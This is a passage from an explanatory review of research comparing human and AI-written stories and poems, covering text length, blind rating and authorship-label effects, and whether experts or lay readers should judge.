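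Tutone and colleagues applied the formula to single stories and described it as independent of length. But for texts of 200 to 500 words and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it differs from the plain share by less than 3 per cent, so longer stories would still have lower scores. Among the human stories, those with higher adjusted scores tended to get lower ratings, especially for elaboration and creativity. The researchers suggest that too much variety in vocabulary can make a story less cohesive. But length alone could produce the pattern, because readers tend to find longer stories more elaborate.

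Truncating stories is a poor choice when people will read them, but it works well for measuring vocabulary variety. A program can count the distinct words in the first 200 words of every story, and because every count is out of 200, no formula is needed to correct for length.

### What short texts cannot test

The easiest way to match lengths is to make every text short, but short texts can't test every storytelling skill. A five-sentence story can test whether a writer has an unusual idea and can end on a twist. It has no space for a subplot or for a character who changes gradually. A 450-word passage shows more of a writer's voice, imagery and rhythm, but it is too short to show whether the writer can make an early detail matter many pages later.

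Researchers who use short texts also have to change their questions. Li and colleagues wanted to use the 14 questions from the *New Yorker* study, which were written for stories of about 1,000 words or more. They decided that several of these questions assumed material that a story of 200 to 600 words doesn't contain, so they replaced all 14 with four broad questions, one for each Torrance quality. Under the original questions, both human and AI stories might have failed on pacing because they were too short for the pace to change.

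*StoryScope* gives the best picture of the differences that appear in longer texts. GPT-5.1 compared human and AI stories written from the same premises and proposed 304 questions whose answers might differ between the two. Gemini 3 Flash then answered those questions for all 61,608 stories. As a check, two people answered 240 of the questions, and their agreement with Gemini was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

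| | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the story's themes | 52% | 77% |
| Story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's own choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Story presents the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Emotions appear mainly as physical sensations | 38% | 81% |
| Story refers to real books or authors by name | 47% | 24% |

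The human stories jumped around in time more, and their surprises more often changed the meaning of earlier scenes. A reader could notice the physical sensations in a 450-word passage, but not the missing subplots or the tidy resolution.

Each model's stories also had distinctive patterns. Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in any others, and GPT-5.4 often used gossip to advance the plot. These patterns seem to involve more than style. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overwritten description and similar faults, the detection program's score on them fell only from 95.5 to 93.9.

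The percentages in the table cover all the stories without matching them for length. Subplots take up space, so some of the gap in subplots could come from the three models that wrote half as much as the prompts asked for. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers listed a difference only if it held for all five models, including Claude and GPT-5.4, which wrote slightly more than the human authors on average. The human stories also came from published anthologies, so editors had already chosen them. No reader rated any of the stories for quality, and a story with no subplot and a clear moral may still be very good.

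Sui and colleagues found a difference that appears even later in a story. Over the last fifth of the story, their forecasting model's guesses about the ending were wrong 61 per cent of the time for *New Yorker* stories and 22 per cent of the time for stories by the ten AI models. A study that shows readers only the opening would miss this difference.

Neither study provides much evidence about novels. Half of the human stories in *StoryScope* were about 5,000 words or shorter, and Sui and colleagues make no claims about longer texts. They expect their measure to stop working on novels, because almost any guess about the ending from the first few chapters would be wrong, whether a human or an AI wrote the book.

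Human judges also need much more time to compare long texts. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read two 450-word passages in less than four minutes, but needs 40 minutes for two 5,000-word stories. Collecting the 10,920 choices in the MFA contest with stories of that length would have taken more than 7,000 hours of reading. This is probably the main reason most experiments with human judges use short texts, while both of these studies of longer fiction relied mainly on models to do the reading.

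## Can raters be kept from knowing who wrote the text?

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a story can affect the score they give it, even when the stories being compared follow the same brief and are the same length. Researchers therefore usually ask for blind ratings. Removing the author's name is easy, but it is much harder to keep readers from guessing who wrote the story.

### Crossing the labels

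Researchers can measure how beliefs about who wrote a text affect its ratings by attaching true and false labels to the texts. In a crossed design, some readers see a story labelled as human and others see the same story labelled as AI, whether a person or a model wrote it. Here are some invented average scores out of five.

| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 3.4 | 3.2 |
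| Model stories | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The model stories score 0.2 points higher than the human ones under either label, which is the effect of the text. Both sets of stories score 0.2 points higher with the human label, which is the effect of the label. A researcher who used only true labels would see both sets score 3.4 and report a tie.

*Bot or not* (Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, 2026), published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, used a crossed design. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The researchers told each reader that a person or an AI had written the story, and sometimes this was false. Readers rated the AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent more engaging, and believing that a person was the author added another 3 per cent (Il Foglio,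 *If the stories written by AI are more in line*, 2026). The highest ratings went to AI stories labelled as human, as dpa reported. If the two effects simply add up, using only true labels would have roughly halved the AI stories' lead on quality.

The finding about labels is more secure than the finding about the stories. Readers got their labels at random and the text was the same under each label, so little besides the label could explain the difference. But the comparison between human and AI writing rests on three stories from each side, and adding readers can't make up for that. A single dull human story would be a third of the human sample. Appel, Malecki and colleagues reduced this risk by having 100 students and ChatGPT write stories from the same 100 prompts, then giving each reader one of the 200 stories at random.

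### Labels on a pair of passages

A label may matter more when readers see two texts side by side. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the plainest version in each of the 30 styles, from a one-line instruction. Then 556 people each read five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the named style. A third saw no labels, a third saw true labels and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

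| Labels | People chose the AI passage | Models chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the AI passage's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 points among models. The first version alone would have suggested that people slightly prefer GPT-4's imitations, while the second alone would have shown no clear preference.

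The labels also differed in more than authorship. One credited "Queneau (transl. Wright)", a famous writer and his translator, while the other credited GPT-4 and used the word "generated". Haverals and Martin found an effect about as large when they repeated the experiment with plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and with "an award-winning AI". But they ran these checks only on the model judges, so Queneau's reputation may explain some of the 13.7-point effect among people.

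One of the styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e". The translator, Barbara Wright, never used the letter, while GPT-4 used it nine times. The model judges chose GPT-4's version 29 per cent of the time when it was correctly labelled and 64 per cent when it was labelled as human-written, and one of them praised it under the false label for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". Human judges chose it less often under the false label, 18 per cent of the time compared with 39 per cent, though only about 30 people judged the lipogram under each set of labels.

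All 13 models were more sensitive to the labels than people were on average. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages that the same 14 had written, and false labels still shifted their choices by 25.8 points. Anyone who uses an LLM judge therefore needs to remove authors' names from everything in the prompt, including file names and headings. That may not be enough if the judge can recognise the author from the prose.

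### A penalty that was hard to reduce

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tried to eliminate the effect of AI labels on readers' ratings. Their paper in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. They kept each text the same and changed only what they told readers about its author. Ratings were 6.2 per cent lower on average when readers believed that AI was involved, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

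*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports several attempts to reduce the penalty readers give a text when told that AI wrote it, none of which worked reliably. The experiments used poems and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, and characters who were people, animals, aliens or robots. Some readers judged the text as art and others judged its coherence. Some first looked at an article about how capable AI had become, or were given a name and gender for the AI. Humanising the AI seemed to make the penalty worse in one experiment, but the result didn't appear again in two further attempts. Readers told that a person had used AI as a tool marked the text down about as much as if AI had written it alone. The penalty was still there in the last experiment, which used prize-winning stories by people.

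The researchers think the main reason is that readers see AI writing as less authentic. Once they adjusted for how authentic readers found a text, the effect of the label mostly disappeared. This is plausible, but readers rated both the text and its authenticity after seeing the label, so a reader who already dislikes a story because of its label may call it inauthentic for the same reason.

The word "penalty" also implies that readers are marking AI down, when they could be marking people up. An experiment with only two labels can't distinguish these, because the gap between the labels is the same either way. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023), a study of persuasive writing, concluded that readers were marking people up. A third group with no label can help to settle this, since their ratings should be close to those for the human label if readers are marking AI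 down, and close to those for the AI label if they are marking people up. But readers without a label still assume something about the author, and fewer of them may now assume that it was a person.

### Do readers pay less?

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether lower ratings go with less willingness to pay. They told 654 Americans about the author Jason Brown and gave them a story, written by GPT-4, that was supposed to represent his work. Half of the participants learned that GPT-4 had written it, and the other half believed that Brown had.

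The story stopped halfway. Participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much would pay the price drawn and read on. Participants had no reason to misstate what the ending was worth to them, because their offer affected only whether they bought it, not the price.

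Participants who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they spent about as long reading as the other group and offered almost the same amounts of money and work, with differences of 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Even the 37 per cent of participants who said they would pay more for human writing made similar offers under both labels.

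The experiment isn't precise enough to show that the lower ratings didn't carry over to participants' offers. Among all participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer about 4.8 cents higher, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should go with a drop of about 1.3 cents in offers. Abel and Johnson could rule out only effects larger than 0.18 standard deviations of the offers, or roughly two to three cents, so they could have missed a drop of the expected size.

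Caution is also needed because someone who has read half a story may pay to find out what happens even if they think it is badly written. This story was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, so an AI label may have made it more interesting as well as less authentic. In one of their 16 experiments, Raj and his colleagues also offered readers the chance to give up ten cents to read another text. The label made no clear difference to that choice, but it had no clear overall effect on the ratings in that experiment either.

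### When the prose gives it away

All these effects can occur without any label if readers guess who wrote the text. The two graduate students in the 2024 study of five-sentence stories guessed correctly 94 per cent of the time, so their ratings were not blind in practice.

How much damage this does depends on how often readers suspect each kind of text. If a belief works like a label, then:

bias against model texts = label effect × (share of model texts that readers take for AI − share of human texts that they take for AI)

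If readers are 94 per cent accurate on both human and AI texts, they take 94 per cent of the AI texts and 6 per cent of the human texts for AI, so 88 per cent of the label effect remains in the supposedly blind comparison. At 75 per cent accuracy, half of it remains. If readers are no better than chance, the bias is zero, even if they suspect every text, because they mark down both kinds of text equally.

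This gives a rough answer to whether the two students' ratings reflected a dislike of AI writing. The average penalty of 6.2 per cent would be about 0.2 points on scores like theirs, and 88 per cent of that is about 0.16. They rated the human stories 1.25 points higher. To explain the whole gap, their dislike would have to be more than seven times as strong as the average in those 16 experiments. Graduate students with writing experience may well dislike AI writing more than other people do, but a sevenfold difference seems large.

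Other readers do much worse at guessing. In their follow-up experiments, Sears and Weisberg gave 905 people both human and AI stories and asked who had written each. Participants did no better than chance. Il Foglio reports that they were right 39 per cent of the time in one experiment and 52 per cent in the other. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

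If chance was 50 per cent, 39 per cent is too low for several hundred people to have been guessing at random. They most likely preferred the AI stories and assumed that the better story must be the human one. Putting 39 per cent accuracy into the formula gives a negative number, so these readers would penalise the human stories in a blind rating. The researcher Jeff Hancock, in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, blames flawed rules of thumb for people's mistakes about AI text. Readers who share a rule will make the same mistake, so a larger sample wouldn't cancel out their errors.

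According to the research review in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, readers are often confident even when they are guessing at random, and the length of a text affects their accuracy. The program that identified AI stories so well in *StoryScope* learned from thousands of examples, while a reader with one story has nothing to compare it with. Readers probably become more accurate as they read more. Fine-tuning can remove some of the clues, as it did for the detector in the MFA contest, but researchers can't then present the results as those of the ordinary model.

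### When readers know that AI is in the pool

In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that he asked visitors to rate each one and say whether a person or an AI had written it. They couldn't reliably tell, and they preferred the AI stories. The human authors, who included Robin Hobb and Lawrence himself, have together sold around 15 million books, according to Lawrence (2025).

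Everyone who took part knew that AI had written some of the stories, and many probably tried to guess which. They may have thought more about whether a metaphor sounded like ChatGPT than about whether they liked it. Two small Italian experiments handled this differently. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) asked 69 translators how likely it was that AI had written each of three stories, and the average answers were inconclusive. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia without telling them where the stories came from. The readers slightly preferred the AI stories.

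Researchers can avoid mentioning AI at all. In the unlabelled version of Haverals and Martin's experiment, the word appeared nowhere in the instructions or on the screen. But participants then agree to take part without knowing something they might object to, so researchers should tell them afterwards. This approach also works less well as AI writing becomes more common, because readers may suspect it anyway.

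### Rating first, guessing afterwards

Asking readers to guess the author before they rate a text is a mistake, because their guess then acts as a label. Merely raising the question may also affect how they read. *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2024) describes an experiment with factual texts in which people read differently when they first had to think about how the text had been produced.

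Readers should therefore rate a story before they guess who wrote it. But if they do both for several stories in turn, only the first rating is free of suspicion, because from the second story onwards they know they will be asked about authorship. Researchers can hold back all the guesses until readers have finished rating, though by then some will have forgotten the early stories and will need to see them again. Giving each reader only one story solves the problem best, but it requires many more readers. The 2024 study would have needed 1,365 lay readers instead of 96, and probably even more for an equally precise result, because generous and harsh raters would no longer rate the same stories. This design also rules out asking readers to choose between two stories.

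Comparing human and model stories only among readers who guessed that a person wrote them seems to hold belief constant, but it can remove a real difference in ratings. Suppose eight readers each rate one story, and their beliefs about the author don't affect their ratings. Afterwards, readers who gave a 4 or a 5 guess that a person wrote the story, and the rest guess AI. The comparison then includes only ratings of 4 and 5, so it leaves out the low ratings that may have separated the human stories from the model stories.

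| | All ratings | Average | Average if guessed human | Average if guessed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Model stories | 3, 4, 5, 5 | 4.25 | 4.67 | 3.0 |

In the example, the model stories are really 0.75 points ahead, but their lead shrinks to 0.17 among readers who guessed human and to 0.5 among those who guessed AI. Readers who guessed human also gave much higher ratings than those who guessed AI. This looks like a large penalty for AI authorship, but no reader in the example cares who wrote the stories. Readers based their guesses on their ratings. The 39 per cent accuracy in Sears and Weisberg's experiment suggests that real readers do something similar.

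The guesses are still useful. Researchers should report how often readers were right about human texts and model texts separately, because the formula needs both rates. If readers were near chance on both, the blinding worked well enough. If they weren't, researchers can measure the label effect for these texts and this kind of reader in a separate group given randomly assigned labels, then estimate how much it affected the blind ratings. This means recruiting more people and giving some of them false labels. The correction is only approximate, because readers who work out for themselves that a machine wrote a story may react more strongly than readers who see it on a label.

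Recruiting raters who know little about AI would make blinding easier, since they are worse at spotting AI text. But the results would then apply to a group that is probably shrinking. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports a series of experiments in which people told AI justifications for moral and other choices from human ones with accuracy above chance but below 75 per cent.

### Is the author part of what readers value?

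All these remedies assume that readers' beliefs about the author are a source of error. Il Foglio calls the idea that a story is worth more because a life and hard work lie behind it "an aesthetic prejudice". *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also treats the effect of these beliefs as a bias. Its raters couldn't tell human from AI text in summaries, rephrased passages and persuasive writing, but they strongly preferred text labelled "Human Generated", even when the label was false. When the model judges excused nine forbidden letters, they were wrong under any theory of literature.

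Readers use what they know about an author to work out what a text means. Haverals and Martin cite an experiment in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful, and interpreted them more richly, when they thought a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. This may be reasonable, since a poet who chose an odd word may have had a reason worth looking for. Similarly, in Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers who knew that AI had written the first half of a story were 8.5 percentage points more likely to expect the professor in it to use AI for his own writing. It was reasonable for them to treat the author as evidence about the plot.

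Some readers care who wrote a text for reasons that have nothing to do with the words. Among the participants who said they would pay more for human writing, 81 per cent thought it was more meaningful, 64 per cent cared about writers' livelihoods and 33 per cent had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. Raters who don't know who wrote a text can't take the writer's livelihood into account, and someone who prefers hand-made furniture for similar reasons isn't making a mistake about the furniture. These participants didn't offer more money for the human ending, which counts against this view. But they made their offers in private, and Abel and Johnson point out that people may pay extra for human work partly so that others can see them do it.

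I think whether to hide the author depends on the question a study is asking. To find out whether a model has learned to write well, researchers should hide the author, because a label can change the score without changing the text. To predict how a book will sell with "written by AI" on the cover, they should show the label, because buyers will see it. Results from labeled texts will probably go out of date sooner, because the penalty for the AI label depends on what people think of AI. Raj told PsyPost that the penalty had lasted through roughly two years of data collection, but the readers in those experiments gave their ratings in 2023 and 2024.

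## Should experts or ordinary readers judge?

Even when readers don't know who wrote a text, the result can depend on who the readers are. In the 2024 study of five-sentence stories, two graduate students preferred the human stories, while lay readers preferred the models' stories. Trained writers and lay readers also disagreed about prompted models in the MFA contest. Long before language models existed, psychologists who study human creativity argued about whether untrained judges are good enough. Many of them use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982.

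### Creativity as whatever the experts agree on

Amabile defined a product as creative to the degree that "appropriate observers independently agree" that it is (quoted in Cseh and Jeffries, *A scattered CAT*, 2019). She did not try to list what makes something creative. The appropriate observers she meant were people who know the field, such as poets for poems.

A researcher sets everyone the same or a similar task and gives the results to several such judges. The judges work alone, see the products in different random orders, and rate each one relative to the others, without training or set criteria. If their ratings agree closely enough (the usual minimum is 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement), the researcher averages them to get each product's creativity score. When a task is new, judges should also rate qualities such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check that they aren't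 simply calling well-made products creative.

Few comparisons of human and AI writing follow these rules. Experts in the *New Yorker* study answered 14 questions, and Ismayilzada and colleagues gave their judges definitions. These questions and definitions help explain a verdict, but they also mean the judges are partly applying the researchers' idea of creativity.

Because the scores are relative, a human story's score also depends on which model stories the researcher compares it with. The same story will score higher among weak stories than among strong ones.

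### What agreement figures measure

Suppose four readers mark two human stories and two model stories out of five.

| | Human story A | Human story B | Model story C | Model story D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reader 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Reader 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reader 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

The human and model stories have the same average mark, but two readers love the human stories and two love the model stories. The correlation between two readers' marks, which can run from −1 to 1, is 0.8 for readers with the same preference and −0.8 or −1 for readers with opposite preferences. Its average over all six pairs is −0.33. With 100 readers, 25 of them marking like each of these four, the average correlation would be −0.01, about what 100 people marking at random would produce. Near-zero agreement can therefore come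 from careless readers or from sincere readers with opposite tastes, and the average mark doesn't reveal either.

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure how much judges agree on yes/no questions, after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each say yes to half of twenty stories, they will agree on about ten by chance. If they agree on fourteen, that is four more than chance out of a possible ten, so kappa is 0.4.

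Other figures, such as coefficient alpha and some versions of the intraclass correlation, measure how stable a whole panel's average is. The Spearman–Brown formula links this to r, the typical correlation between two individual judges, for a panel of k judges:

panel agreement = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between individual judges' ratings (r) is 0.12, the average rating has a reliability of 0.58 with a panel of ten and 0.94 with a panel of 106, although individual judges agree no better in the larger panel.

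Most of the figures below come from Marco and colleagues' 2025 comparison of datasets. One of those datasets, HANNA, contains 96 human stories and 960 stories by ten older programs.

| Texts | Judges | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* plots | Three experts per story | Correlation of total scores | 0.69 |
| Pterodactyl duel | Two writing students per story | Kappa | 0.48 |
| HANNA | Three crowd workers per story | Intraclass correlation, panel average | 0.29–0.56 |
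| Five-sentence stories | Two graduate students | Intraclass correlation | 0.62–0.90 |
| Five-sentence stories | Five lay readers per story | Intraclass correlation | 0.43–0.71 |

The measures differ, so the table doesn't give a precise ranking of the panels. None of the figures is close to zero, but the HANNA figures are for averages of three people's ratings. By the formula above, agreement between two individual crowd workers would be only 0.12 to 0.30.

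Judges also agree more easily when one side's stories are much better, as the *New Yorker* authors' stories were in 2023. The same experts would probably agree less about human and model stories of similar quality.

### How many judges, and how expert?

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 205 students each wrote a science-fiction haiku in about ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. Alpha was 0.94 for the students and 0.83 for the poets, but alpha rises with the number of raters, and there were ten times as many students. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.12 between two individual students and 0.33 between two poets. To reach an alpha of 0.80, a panel would need roughly 30 students or eight poets.

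Adding more students would make their average more stable but barely bring it closer to the poets'. The two groups' averages correlated at only 0.22, or about 0.24 after correcting for the remaining noise in both. The students shared a taste to some extent, but it differed from the poets'.

Kaufman and colleagues also report that the students gave higher ratings than the poets, averaging 4.47 against 3.09. These averages are hard to interpret because the instructions asked raters to spread the poems roughly evenly over the six levels, which would give an average near 3.5, and because the highest student average for any poem is listed as 6.88, although the scale's maximum is 6.

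Lay readers agreed with experts much more closely on stories. In their review *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) report a correlation of 0.71 between expert and novice ratings of students' short stories. They suggest that the gap between experts and novices depends on how much specialist knowledge a field requires. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* argues that judges need little more than literacy to rate ideas for unusual uses of a brick.

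Many studies compromise by using quasi-experts, who have some training but no standing in the field. Kaufman and Baer describe a study of 27 stories and 28 poems in which gifted young writers' ratings correlated with experts' at 0.77 and 0.78. Schoolteachers and creativity researchers also agreed fairly well with creative writers, at 0.67 to 0.87. According to Cseh and Jeffries, quasi-experts could stand in for experts in a writing task but not in product design. MFA students are therefore a reasonable choice for judging fiction.

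But studies define "expert" differently. *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, a study of how to score stories, reserved the term for people who had an MFA in creative writing, a doctorate in English, or long experience of publishing and assessing writing. Students with some experience of creativity research counted as quasi-experts. By that standard, the two "experts" who judged the five-sentence stories were probably quasi-experts.

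Five to ten expert judges is a common recommendation, although Amabile's panels ranged from three to 21. All this evidence comes from human work, much of it by students, so a panel that can replace experts for student stories may not be able to replace them for model stories, which tend to be fluent and full of stock phrases. Lay readers may differ most from experts when a story's polish and originality don't match.

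### Lay readers and the famous poets

The best-known result with lay readers comes from a 2024 study of poetry by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, which used ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model at the time. As Davis (2024) recounts in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, they took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, then asked ChatGPT for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, whatever their quality. Readers who tried to tell the human poems from ChatGPT's were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

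In a second experiment, readers rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the ratings of the 230 readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems. When rating how good the poems were, these readers gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18.

Porter and Machery's explanation was that the AI poems were easier to read, because their mood and theme were clear at once, while the human poems needed more time than most participants would give them. In the first experiment, participants wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about human poems than about AI poems. Porter and Machery also proposed that readers expected to like human poetry more, so they took enjoying a poem as a sign that a human wrote it. The reanalysis fits this proposal, since each extra point for quality went with a rise of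 11.5 percentage points in the share of readers who called the poem human.

Davis, a computer scientist, accepts the ease-of-reading explanation but rejects the study's claim that AI poetry is "indistinguishable" from human poetry. He found that one simple rule correctly classified about 88 per cent of the AI poems and the same share of the human ones. Under this rule, a poem counts as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The readers failed because they didn't know what to look for, and Davis expects that five examples of each kind would have taught them. One of the "imitations" of Chaucer was also the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing.

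The choice of poems may have made the human poems harder to like. In the rating experiment, the human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, while the AI poems imitated five other poets, so readers never compared a poet with an imitation of that poet. Four of the five Chaucer poems in the collection are in Middle English, so the one readers rated probably was too. Davis thinks poets who wrote for a wide audience, such as Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker, might have done better.

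Poets and their advocates had other objections. In Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death*, Jen Benka, a former head of the Academy of American Poets, points out that all ten poets were white and seven were born in the nineteenth century or earlier. She thinks rhyme, which is easy to recognise, may have favoured ChatGPT, and she rejects the idea that poems in general require in-depth analysis. *Radical technology*, a commentary in The Bookseller, argues that people in a test naturally choose whatever fits their idea of a poem.

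More recent studies have found that readers still struggle to identify AI poems, but the studies don't establish which poems experts would prefer. For *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues had GPT-4.5 continue Czech poems. Their 126 readers identified the author correctly 45.8 per cent of the time and rated the AI stanzas at least as highly as the human ones. A background in literature didn't help, but only nine participants had an advanced or professional one. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates labelled 54 per cent of human poems and 52 per cent of AI poems as human. The researchers had picked the 18 AI poems from 30, partly to avoid near-duplicates.

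### A model of each reader's taste

Marco and colleagues sorted six comparisons by who wrote the human texts and who judged them. They attribute the conflicting results mainly to readers' tastes. Besides the studies already described, the six include one that compared film synopses by a small fine-tuned model with synopses by people, and one that used an LLM as the judge.

| Comparison | Human writers | Judges | Did AI do better? |
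|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses, small model | Average writers | Average readers | Yes |
| Porter and Machery's poems | Famous poets | Average readers | Yes |
| Pterodactyl duel | Writing students | Writing students | About even |
| Stories scored by a model | Average writers | LLM judge | Even |
| *New Yorker* plots | Professionals | Literary experts | No |
| Pron's synopses | Professional | Literary experts | No |

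The judges' expertise seems to decide the result, but no case in the table has literary experts judging average writers' work. Experts saw the strongest human prose, so its quality could also explain why they preferred it. The MFA contest gives cleaner evidence because experts and lay readers judged the same passages, and experts chose prompted GPT-4o's passages far less often than lay readers did.

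To study taste directly, Marco and colleagues combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers.

| Dataset | AI / human texts | Readers | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses, small model | 61 / 61 | 68 business students | Mostly surface-focused |
| HANNA | 960 / 96 | 10 crowd workers | Mostly surface-focused |
| Pterodactyl duel | 60 / 5 | 10 writing students | Mixed |
| Pron's synopses | 120 / 60 | 6 critics and scholars | Mostly holistic |
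| *New Yorker* plots | 36 / 12 | 7 experts | Mostly holistic |

(The original *New Yorker* study had ten expert judges, but only seven appear here.) The analysis had five steps.

1. They computed 17 features of every story, such as average sentence length, vocabulary variety, how positive the mood was and how much it varied, how similar neighbouring sentences were, and how many kinds of rhetorical device appeared.
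2. They added up each reader's marks for a story and rescaled the totals so that the reader's lowest became 0 and their highest became 1. For a reader whose totals ran from 20 to 80, a story with 50 would score 0.5.
3. They paired up the stories that a reader had scored differently. Each pair became a list of differences, such as "six more words per sentence, less positive mood", with a label for which story the reader preferred.
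4. For each reader, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the preferred story from the differences.
5. They measured how much each forest relied on each feature, and grouped readers whose forests relied on similar ones.

The readers fell into two clusters. Surface-focused readers, mostly lay people, gave weight to features such as sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and readability. Holistic readers, mostly experts, gave weight to features such as the variety of themes, changes in mood, the rhythm of long and short sentences, and rhetorical devices. The writing students were split between the clusters. The clustering program had no information about who was an expert, so the researchers regard the match between cluster and expertise as evidence that the two tastes are real.

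The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because no reader appears in more than one dataset. The experts judged professional writers against GPT-4 and similar models, while the lay readers judged amateurs against much weaker programs. A feature can become important simply because it separates the two sides in one dataset. For example, sentence lengths vary much more in Pron's synopses than in GPT-4's, with a standard deviation of about 24 words against 17. A critic who liked Pron only for his jokes would therefore seem to prefer varied sentence lengths. Lay readers and experts would have to judge the same stories to show whether their tastes differ.

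Some of the features are also doubtful. The vocabulary measure divides a number of words by a number of segments, so it can't be negative, but its averages for the film synopses are −646 for human texts and −239 for AI texts. Marco and colleagues use these figures as evidence that lay readers like a rich vocabulary. Their measure of predictability adds up a value for every word without dividing by the number of words, so longer texts generally score higher. It averages about 20,000 for *New Yorker* stories and 1,000 for human synopses of about 80 words.

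Even with better measurements, 17 features can describe only part of a reader's taste. They leave out allusions to other books, how a story is framed, and whether a reader cares what happens to the characters. The forests also show that a feature matters to a reader but not whether the reader wants more or less of it, so the researchers inferred the direction from the texts each group tended to prefer. They acknowledge that showing what causes a preference would require an experiment that changes one feature at a time.

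### Whose taste should count?

One reason to use experts is that they know what other writers have already done. A phrase that seems fresh to someone who reads two novels a year may be a cliché to an editor. Kaufman and Baer point out that non-experts could agree on the best film of the millennium and still be wrong, and they think expert opinion should take priority when the two conflict. Experts don't always prefer human writing. In the MFA contest, they preferred the AI passages once the model had been fine-tuned.

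Experts judge by the standards of their own time, and Kaufman and Baer concede that a field's greatest advances may need a new generation to recognise them. Literary training also doesn't guarantee good judgment when the author's name is missing. Davis recalls the critic I. A. Richards's 1929 account of an experiment in which students read 13 poems without knowing who wrote them. Many praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received.

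The case for lay readers is that most books are written for them. Kaufman and colleagues compare the Academy Awards, which film professionals decide, with the People's Choice Awards, and note that a studio interested in ticket sales may learn more from the public. Davis thinks the real Whitman is incomparably better than ChatGPT's cheerful, shallow imitation, but says that preferring the imitation may be perfectly reasonable.

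Lay readers may not be the audience for the work, though. In Porter and Machery's study, 90.4 per cent of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, so most of them don't buy poetry. A publisher who wants to know whether AI poems would sell should ask people who regularly read poems, whether or not they have studied them. The same goes for romance or crime fiction, whose regular readers may know the clichés better than a professor of literature.

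Marco and colleagues reject the assumption that each story has a single correct score and that differences between readers are noise. In their view, opposite preferences between two groups are a finding in themselves, and the average of the two may not match any real reader. Expertise is only one of the differences that matter. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor*, op 't Hof, Hu and colleagues (2025) had students in China and the Netherlands, along with two AI systems, rate 16 stories from both cultures. The judges rated stories from their own culture as more appropriate. With only 16 stories, a few unusual ones could have affected this result, but it is a reason not to treat all lay readers as one group.

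Some disagreement between readers is noise, because readers get tired, misread instructions or rush through to get paid. Researchers can partly separate this noise from differences in taste by having each reader rate a few texts a second time at the end. A reader who dislikes ornate prose should mark it down both times, while someone who clicks at random will often contradict their earlier ratings.

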